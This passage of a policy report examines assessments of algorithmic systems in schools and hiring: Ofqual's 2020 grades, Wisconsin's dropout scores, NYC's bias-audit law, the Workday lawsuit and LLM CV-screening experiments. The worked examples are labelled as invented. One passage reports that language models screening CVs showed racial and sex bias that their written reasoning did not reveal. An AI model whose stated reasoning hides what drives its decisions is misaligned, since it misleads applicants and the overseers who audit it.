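| Schools whose classes counted as small | 72.4% | 8.3% |
| A and A* grades above the statistical prediction | 19.7 points | 0.5 points |

Small classes in subjects such as Latin are more common at private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Results at each type of school also change in normal years, so the exception for small classes may not explain the whole difference. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off pupils at the top grades and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades, so the model did not simply favour richer pupils.

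Appeals were the weakest part. Pupils could not appeal against their place in the ranking, and only schools could challenge the calculation, on limited grounds. There was no exam paper to re-mark. Pupils could sit an exam in the autumn, but too late for most university courses starting that year.

Outsiders had little chance to find these problems. According to HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), a parliamentary committee asked Ofqual to publish its method immediately, but Ofqual refused because schools could then have worked out their results early. It presented an outline on 21 July and released the full report on results day. Ofqual's concern was reasonable, but it could have let independent reviewers run the model in confidence.

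A better assessment alone would probably not have stopped the model. The exams were already cancelled, and ministers had fixed the aim. Using only teachers' grades would also have been unfair, because it would have rewarded schools that guessed generously. But an assessor who asked what happens to the 35th pupil could have improved the safeguards. Ofqual could have prevented the model from failing anyone whom a teacher had passed, or from lowering a grade by more than one step. The second limit would have changed only 3.5% of A-level grades. Ofqual could also have set up quick appeals that considered a pupil's own work. If ministers had still found the result indefensible, they would have had weeks instead of days to warn universities.

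A fixed formula like Ofqual's might not count as AI under the EU AI Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A school authority should therefore decide which systems to assess based on their effect on pupils.

### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department launched a Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk.

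*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the risk labels of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later graduation outcomes. The system sorted pupils well, as nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the threshold between moderate and high risk. These pupils were almost alike except for the label, so any difference in graduation should come from the label and how schools responded to it. Pupils just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have helped considerably or not at all. The method also can't measure the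 label's effect on pupils far from the threshold.

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. That probably helps explain the weak result. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial with 73 schools in which a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on the other outcomes measured. In *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, Clausen reports better completion at schools that used such a system intensively, although schools that are keen to use one may differ in other ways.

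The Wisconsin study also tested directing help to schools according to their circumstances, an alternative to individual scores that an assessor could easily overlook. Once the researchers knew a pupil's school and district, facts about the individual added little to the prediction. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that directing help to schools would have raised graduation at least as much as individual scores, for less money and without labelling any child.

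The researchers' argument assumes that help works about equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. It also doesn't account for struggling pupils in prosperous districts, and the researchers warn against applying it to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City. Still, an assessment that compared the system only with having no system would have missed the strongest alternative.

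The scores also treated racial groups differently, in ways that seem to conflict. The department's own analysis found that the rate of false alarms (pupils the system flagged who graduated on time) was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Perdomo and colleagues found that, among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils had scores of about 0.35 and the others about 0.6. A lower score means a higher predicted risk, so a school that started with the pupils at highest predicted risk would reach the white pupils first.

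Both findings can be true. Black pupils in Wisconsin graduate on time less often than white pupils (75% against 94% in 2019–20), so more of those who do graduate resemble, in the data a model uses, pupils who won't. Which problem is worse depends on what the label leads to. If it leads to tutoring, the harm is being placed later in the queue, but if it makes teachers expect less of a pupil, the harm comes from false alarms. The department could not tell which problem was worse because it had no records of what schools did.

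In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend, a Black student, said she was shocked to learn that an algorithm used race to predict pupils' futures. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the Dropout Early Warning System's scores in October 2023 and told schools to use local data, according to its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

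### A chatbot that raised practice scores

A tutoring tool can also do its task well without helping pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutor version, developed with input from teachers, that gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took a test without AI. The table gives the results reported in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

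| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice problems solved | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | No difference |

The researchers think pupils relied too heavily on the ordinary chatbot. A supplier that published only practice results could have advertised both products as successes. The tutor version avoided the harm, which supports the English rule about hints, but it didn't raise test scores. A school needs another reason to pay for such a tool, such as pupils enjoying the work more, or evidence of gains over a longer period.

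The experiment used a now-old model in one school and tested pupils only on what they had just practised. Newer models could make copying more tempting, or reduce it by withholding answers at more appropriate times.

Research from 2026 has not settled this. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft released in June, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of Turkish private schools, according to the education think tank FutureEd. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier experiment, suspects that teachers used AI to produce lesson materials with very little input, and that the materials weren't good enough. The new experiment ran in spring 2025, so even it provides little evidence about the models now on sale. A school could run its own small version by having two classes practise with the tool and two without it, then giving all four an unaided test several weeks later.

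### When the people affected are children

A child rights impact assessment is a human rights impact assessment based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The convention makes a child's best interests a primary consideration and gives children a right to be heard in matters that affect them. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the convention called on governments to require businesses to conduct these assessments and publish them. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, sets ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy, fairness and support for children's development. The guidance is voluntary, but schools can use it to assess how an AI system affects children beyond their test scores.

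Consent counts for much less with children. A 12-year-old can't meaningfully agree to years of data collection, and a parent who objects to a school's marking software may have no other school to choose. So the school has to show that its use of AI is good for pupils even if nobody could refuse it, and it should still ask pupils for their views. *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a presentation on the English standards, reports that more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions before the latest update. Pupils could tell a school, for example, whether they would copy a chatbot's hints or stop asking a teacher for help.

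Harm may also appear too late to correct. The first Wisconsin eighth-graders to receive risk scores were due to graduate in 2018, and by then four more year groups had received them. An assessor can't wait that long, so the school needs earlier signs, such as absence or unaided work after one term, and fixed dates for checking them. It should also delete old labels so that a risk score from age 11 doesn't influence a teacher's opinion of a 15-year-old.

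Measures that protect children can also threaten their rights. The Department for Education wants products to log pupils' prompts, detect signs of distress and alert the member of staff responsible for child protection. This could save a suicidal pupil, but it could also discourage pupils from asking about sexuality or trouble at home if they know an adult may find out. In a child rights assessment, assessors would set out the dangers of monitoring and of not monitoring, and ask pupils what they would stop typing if they were monitored. Refusing a tool also has drawbacks, especially for children whose families can't pay for a tutor.

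### Assessing an essay grader

A group of 30 secondary schools in England has 6,000 pupils who write an essay at the end of the year. A mark of 12 out of 20 admits a pupil to an advanced course. Teachers take ten minutes to mark each essay, or 1,000 hours in all, and the group is considering using a language model instead. In the EU, this system would be high-risk on two grounds, because it evaluates learning and determines the level of education a pupil receives.

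The group first considers whether it needs the essay. Teachers could decide who gets in from a year of classwork, or the schools could let anyone try the course for a month. If the course has too few places for open entry and classwork marks differ too much between schools, the essay has a purpose, and the group can then test the grader.

Two teachers independently mark 400 of last year's essays, and a third settles any disagreement. 160 pupils deserved a place by this standard. The group compares the AI grader with a single teacher, the realistic alternative. It then alters 100 of the essays, first adding 150 words of padding and then correcting only the spelling and grammar. Neither change should earn marks in this exam. The results are invented.

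| | One teacher | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused, out of 160 | 14 | 10 |
| Wrongly admitted, out of 240 | 18 | 14 |
| Average change in mark from padding | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Average change from corrected spelling and grammar | +0.5 | +1.3 |

On the original essays, the grader makes 24 mistakes and the teacher makes 32. But last year's pupils wrote those essays for teachers. Once pupils learn that the grader gives longer essays higher marks, they will write longer ones, and those with private tutors will probably find out first. Rewarding correct spelling would also disadvantage pupils with dyslexia and those writing in a second language. The group can easily reduce much of this by setting a word limit and having software correct the spelling and grammar of every essay before the grader sees it, but it then has to repeat the tests.

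The mark should depend only on the pupil's own essay, with no adjustment for the school's past results. A teacher also needs to read the cases in which a mistake is most likely or hardest to discover:

| Essays that a teacher reads | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every essay that the grader marks between 10 and 13 | 1,800 | 300 |
| Other refusals for which the pupil asks for a free second marking | 300 | 50 |
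| A random sample of the remaining refusals | 200 | 33 |
| Five essays from each of 240 classes | 1,200 | 200 |
| Total | 3,500 | 583 |

The random sample is needed because confident families appeal more often than others. Teachers reread each essay without seeing the grader's mark, so they can't simply agree with it. If they overturn more than 10 of the 200 sampled refusals, a limit the group sets in advance, teachers mark every essay again. Teachers mark the last set of essays for their own benefit, because marking shows them what their class hasn't understood.

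These safeguards reduce the saving from 1,000 hours to about 417. The smaller saving may still be worthwhile if teachers use the time to give pupils feedback, but much less so if the schools cut staff.

To look for slower harm, 15 of the schools start this year and 15 wait until next year. After a year, all the pupils write another essay, and teachers mark it without knowing which school it came from. If pupils at the first 15 schools write worse than those at the schools still waiting, the waiting schools don't start. Two years later, the group can use the Wisconsin method to compare pupils who scored 11 with those who scored 12. If both do equally well in their final exams, the cut-off has been keeping pupils out of a course they could have managed, and the group should reconsider it whoever does the marking.

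## Employment

An employer almost never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job, whereas a hospital eventually finds out which of its patients had sepsis. Hiring software can therefore make the same mistake for years without anyone noticing. Laws on hiring software have mostly focused on how many people from each group pass the screening, which is easier to count.

### New York City's bias audit

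New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023, after two delays. It covers software that screens people for a job or a promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must renew the audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

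The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 180 of 600 men (30%) and 84 of 400 women (21%), the impact ratio for women is 0.70 (21 ÷ 30). Under a federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage.

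The guideline is a rule of thumb, and investigators also consider whether the gap could be due to chance. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, and a result of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. Here the result is about 3.2. If 18 of 60 men and 8 of 40 women were selected, the ratio would be slightly worse (0.67), but the test result would be only 1.1. A small employer can therefore have a low ratio that is very weak evidence of a real difference.

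The employer in the first example could reach 0.8 by advancing 12 more women or by rejecting 23 more men, but rejecting more men would not help any applicants.

Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although few employers interview half their applicants. If 52% of the 600 men and 47% of the 400 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 0.90, which suggests little disparity. If the employer then interviews only the top 50 applicants, and 40 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.38.

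### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that picked names at random would be useless, but its impact ratio would be close to 1. The ratio doesn't measure whether the people selected are good at the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job discrimination law, thinks the better question, under civil rights law, is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" According to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an employer in a federal disparate impact case can defend a practice that disadvantages a group as job-related and necessary. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful practice that would have served the employer as well. Evidence of validity is therefore useful for legal defence as well as good management, but Local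 Law 144 doesn't require any.

The ratio also excludes people who never applied or who gave up early. Suppose a tedious online game at the start of the process had led 120 of the 316 women whom the tool rejected to quit. The tool would then have advanced 84 of 280 women, or 30%, and the ratio would have been 1.0, even though no more women would have got an interview.

The audit doesn't cover age or disability. Disability would be hard to include because applicants' problems differ, as with a deaf applicant in a video interview and a dyslexic applicant taking a timed test. Many people also don't disclose a disability to an employer. Assessors have to look for these problems by having disabled people try the process.

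Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on 12 people is mostly noise. This often excludes Indigenous applicants from the results. An employer could combine several years of data or have a person read those applications.

Missing data can matter as much as small numbers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how far the missing data could change each ratio. If another 100 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, 84 of 500 women would have advanced and the ratio would be 0.56. If the tool had advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.23. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the published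 ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

The law also lets employers who use the same tool pool their data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling can hide adverse impact in individual positions. The researchers studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

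The data end in 2022, only 40% of applicants gave their race, and the software assessed applicants through games rather than CVs. Still, the software was in real use, and the vendor says it tries to remove bias from every model. Employers buying such software should ask for results on their own positions.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, more than expected by chance. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers. A bias audit can't detect this, but an assessor can ask the vendor whether it reuses results across employers and whether applicants may retake the assessment.

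### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have been breaking the law. Some used no such software, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied. Many had decided that the law didn't cover them. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the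 same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its process. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

A lawyer said in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* that several clients put their audits aside once the final rules of April 2023 clarified how much weight a tool's output must carry for the law to apply. In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, an industry consultant objected that the law could cover virtually any test, so the city had some reason to limit its scope. Wright and colleagues suggest applying the audit requirement to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. This would cover some harmless tools, but outsiders could tell which employers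 had to publish audits.

Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. In the audits that Wright's team found, only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues examined a later and larger collection, in which 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so the two findings don't conflict, but both come only from employers willing to publish, which included about 2% of the Fortune 500. A few of the audits were close to worthless, such as one that tested a tool on scores from a random number generator.

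Enforcement did little to change employers' calculations. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Enforcement depends largely on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

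The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, warns companies to expect tougher enforcement and advises them to list their hiring tools. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. These signs are promising, but more published audits would be better evidence that the law has started to work.

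The law may also have discouraged employers from using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using them. This might help or hurt applicants, since nobody has to audit the recruiters who took over.

### Workday and the liability of vendors

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who often can't inspect the software they license. A federal case in California could shift some of the responsibility to vendors. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools disproportionately reject Black applicants, people over 40 and disabled people.

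Workday is not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because Workday doesn't recruit candidates. But the court accepted that a vendor can be an employer's "agent" if employers delegate their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

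The rulings in 2026 have mostly kept Mobley v. Workday going. Bussing reads an order of 6 March as changing very little, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June the judge let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California.

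On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

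Whoever wins the dispute over who was scored, employers should keep a record of which software features were on, what score each applicant got and whether a person opened the applicant's file. Without that record, neither side can show what the software did.

Workday has also argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over unintended disparities, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases themselves. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact cases low priority. Even before that, the EEOC had never started a case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Its 2023 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup concerned software that simply rejected everyone above a certain age.

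### California and Illinois

The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025. They don't require employers to test for bias, but when an applicant sues, a court can consider whether the employer did so, how good, recent and broad the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years.

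This seems a better incentive than New York's. An employer gains little from a flattering audit of the wrong data, and an employer that found and fixed a problem is in a stronger position than one that never looked. But nothing happens until somebody sues. California's privacy agency separately requires risk assessments from some employers. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an increasingly complex set of rules.

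An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that employers must now give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, and it forbids using postcodes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. Illinois requires no audit or assessment, but without some kind of test an employer would struggle to know whether it was complying. Colorado would have required assessments, but it repealed that duty before it took effect.

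### Private employers in the EU

From December 2027 the EU AI Act will treat most hiring software as high-risk, along with software that decides on promotion or dismissal, monitors performance, or assigns tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. A city council that uses such software to rank applicants for office jobs will have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, but most private employers, such as supermarkets, are exempt even if they use the same software.

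A possible defence, that employees already have labour law and unions, is fairly convincing for staff but not for applicants, whom no union represents. Private employers do have other duties, which together provide some of the same protection.

| Duty | What a private employer must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Assess risks to people's rights before high-risk processing, which normally includes scoring applicants | Often narrow in practice, and usually unpublished |
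| GDPR limits on automated decisions | Keep a person meaningfully involved in rejections, with few exceptions | A recruiter may just approve the ranking |
| AI Act notice, from December 2027 | Tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and tell applicants that it helps decide about them | Notice gives nobody the power to object |
| Works council rights | Consult, and in some countries get agreement | Depends on the country, and many firms have no council |

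Germany's works councils are among the strongest. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and to adopt guidelines for selecting staff, even if AI helped to write them. The law also presumes that a council needs an expert when it must assess AI. A council that can refuse has much more influence than a regulator that only receives a form. But it answers to current employees, who may not mind if software rejects older applicants.

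The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, but it covers only people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Most of its rules on algorithms apply even if these workers are self-employed. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A platform must seek workers' views for its data protection impact assessment and give the finished assessment to their representatives. At least every two years, it must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must act, and where appropriate change the system or stop using it. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

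A rider in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform. Even so, the directive's duty to respond to bad findings is stronger than anything in Article 27. Oddly, this duty protects delivery riders but not warehouse workers, whose days an algorithm may control just as closely.

### Job quality and the people doing the work

Suppose a warehouse introduces software that assigns pickers each item to fetch and sets a time target for it. The software treats men and women alike, and output rises by 6%. A bias audit would find nothing wrong. But the pickers can no longer choose their route or take an occasional minute of rest, and the targets don't allow for the time it takes to fetch a ladder.

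The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research charity, designed its Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment for AI systems used at work. The assessment covers more than discrimination. The employer and workers identify who is affected and consider the system's likely effect on each of the institute's ten principles of good work, which include fair pay, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing and learning. Workers are involved from the start, and they and the employer agree on changes and keep checking the system after launch.

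The pickers would mention the ladder in the first meeting, whereas an engineer studying average picking times might never notice it. The method is voluntary, though, and there seems to be little public evidence on whether it changes employers' decisions. Workers may also hesitate to criticise a system their manager likes, so a union or another independent person should collect their comments. For a hiring tool, the employer would have to add recent applicants, including some it rejected.

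### Language models that read CVs

Many employers now use general-purpose language models to read job applications. Two experiments from 2025 tested such models by changing the apparent sex and race of otherwise similar candidates, but their results differ on which groups the models disadvantage.

In a *PNAS Nexus* study, An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

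Earlier studies had found that simply instructing a model not to discriminate could remove such bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name and a description of its culture, and by telling the model to accept only the best candidates. The bias returned, with interview rates differing by up to 12%, this time in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Models could also infer a candidate's background from details such as a college, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

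All the models in both experiments are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the disagreement between the experiments suggests that the direction of bias depends on the model, the instructions and the job, so a test of the same model in someone else's set-up is weak evidence for an employer. Removing names is also not enough to prevent bias.

### Assessing a CV-ranking tool

A furniture retailer gets 20,000 applications a year for call-centre jobs and interviews one applicant in ten. Recruiters spend three minutes on each CV, or 1,000 hours a year. The retailer wants a language model to rank the CVs instead. All the results below are invented.

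The retailer first identifies what the job requires, which is explaining things clearly and staying calm with angry customers. A CV contains little evidence of either. A 20-minute exercise, such as replying to a written complaint, would probably provide more, but giving it to everyone would take nearly 6,700 hours of applicants' unpaid time. The retailer therefore decides to keep a CV stage and use the exercise at interview.

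Next it takes 200 CVs from last year that the tool would shortlist, changes one thing at a time and runs them again.

| Change to the CV | Dropped off the shortlist, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| A name suggesting another sex or ethnicity | 6 |
| A one-year career gap | 46 |
| A two-column layout | 31 |

The first row provides a baseline, because the tool is not fully consistent and a few CVs drop out even when nothing has changed. Names make almost no difference beyond that. Career gaps make a large difference, which would hurt people who have been ill or cared for children, and the retailer has no reason to think that a gap makes anyone worse at phone work. The layout problem is a technical fault. The vendor corrects how the tool handles career gaps and layout, and the retailer repeats the test.

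The retailer also pays 15 disabled job seekers to try the whole process. Several say they would never ask for an adjustment if they had to explain their condition first. So the form lets anyone choose, before the tool processes their CV, to have a recruiter read it instead, without giving a reason or medical proof. The retailer reserves interviews for applicants who choose this at the same one-in-ten rate, because the option would be useless if it never led to an interview.

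The retailer can now test whether the ranking predicts anything by assigning 5,000 new applicants at random to recruiters, the tool or a lottery. Each method picks one in ten for interview, and interviewers don't know which method picked whom. The test uses new applicants because the people already hired have all passed the old screen, so looking only at them would be misleading.

| Who chose | Interviewed | Passed the interview |
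|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 200 of 2,000 | 84 (42%) |
| The tool | 200 of 2,000 | 90 (45%) |
| Lottery | 100 of 1,000 | 25 (25%) |

The tool clearly beats the lottery, but it may be no better than the recruiters, because the three-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The reason to buy it is therefore the time it saves. Passing an interview isn't the same as doing the job well, so the retailer should compare the tool's rankings with new employees' work after six months.

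Before the pilot, the retailer wrote down when it would stop:

- The tool doesn't launch if a group of at least 100 applicants has an impact ratio below 0.8 and did better with recruiters, unless the retailer can show that the job requires whatever causes the gap.
- It doesn't launch if its choices pass the interview less often than the recruiters' choices by five points or more.
- After launch, recruiters read 100 random rejections a month. If they would have interviewed more than 15, the tool goes off until someone finds out why.
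- A new version of the model has to pass the altered-CV test before it ranks anyone.

The ratios for sex and race are acceptable. Age is another matter.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' shortlist | 143 of 1,400 | 57 of 600 | 0.93 |
| The tool's shortlist | 154 of 1,400 | 46 of 600 | 0.70 |

The interview results make it less likely that the low ratio was due to chance, which is possible when several groups are checked. Among shortlisted applicants, 61% of those aged 40 and over passed the interview (28 of 46), compared with 40% of younger applicants (62 of 154). The two rates would probably be closer if the tool had applied the same standard to everyone, so it seems to have shortlisted older applicants only when they were unusually good.

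Under the first condition, the tool doesn't launch. The vendor removes the qualification dates after finding that the model gives credit for recent qualifications, which the job doesn't need. The retailer then has to repeat the tool's part of the pilot. A New York bias audit would have missed the problem, because it doesn't cover age.

The assessment should also cover the recruiters' jobs. If they stop reading ordinary CVs and spend the day on rejections and complaints, the work may become more tiring, and they may lose their sense of what a typical applicant looks like. The retailer could ask them about this after a month and let each recruiter keep reading some CVs from scratch.

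### Employers' objections

Cost is the most common complaint. The retailer's assessment might take 240 hours of staff time, about a quarter of the time the tool saves in its first year. That includes the time for roughly 40 extra interviews to make up for the lottery, which produced about 17 fewer successful candidates than the recruiters would have found in the same number of interviews. The tool would save a company with 500 applications a year only 25 hours, so that company should probably read the CVs without it.

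Employers also say that vendors should do the testing, since they built the software and can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Employers are partly right, because a vendor can run the altered-CV test once for everybody, and the Workday case may give vendors a stronger reason to do so. But the results at pymetrics varied by position, so an employer still needs figures for its own jobs and cut-off.

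Fixing a disparity may itself be illegal. US law forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer can't add points until the ratio reaches 0.8. It can, however, drop a criterion for everyone if the job doesn't need it, as the retailer did with career gaps and dates.

The objection about legal exposure is harder to answer. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues estimate that breaking Local Law 144 costs at most about $547,500 a year ($1,500 × 365). A discrimination case can cost far more, so a cautious lawyer may well advise against publishing. DLA Piper suggests having outside counsel review existing audits under legal privilege, which helps an employer find problems but keeps the findings from applicants.

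Employers also take a risk by not testing, because they can be liable for disparities they never measured, and in California the lack of testing can count against them. Employers could reasonably ask to publish their recruiters' impact ratios beside the tool's, because a ratio of 0.85 is an improvement if the recruiters' ratio is 0.75.

Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by giving employers limited protection when they publish audits. A rule could bar plaintiffs from using a published audit as evidence for six months, provided that the employer corrects the problem or stops using the tool in that time. Applicants could still sue on other evidence, and employers would have less reason to hide a bad result. A complete exemption from lawsuits would be too generous, since it would leave rejected applicants with no legal remedy.
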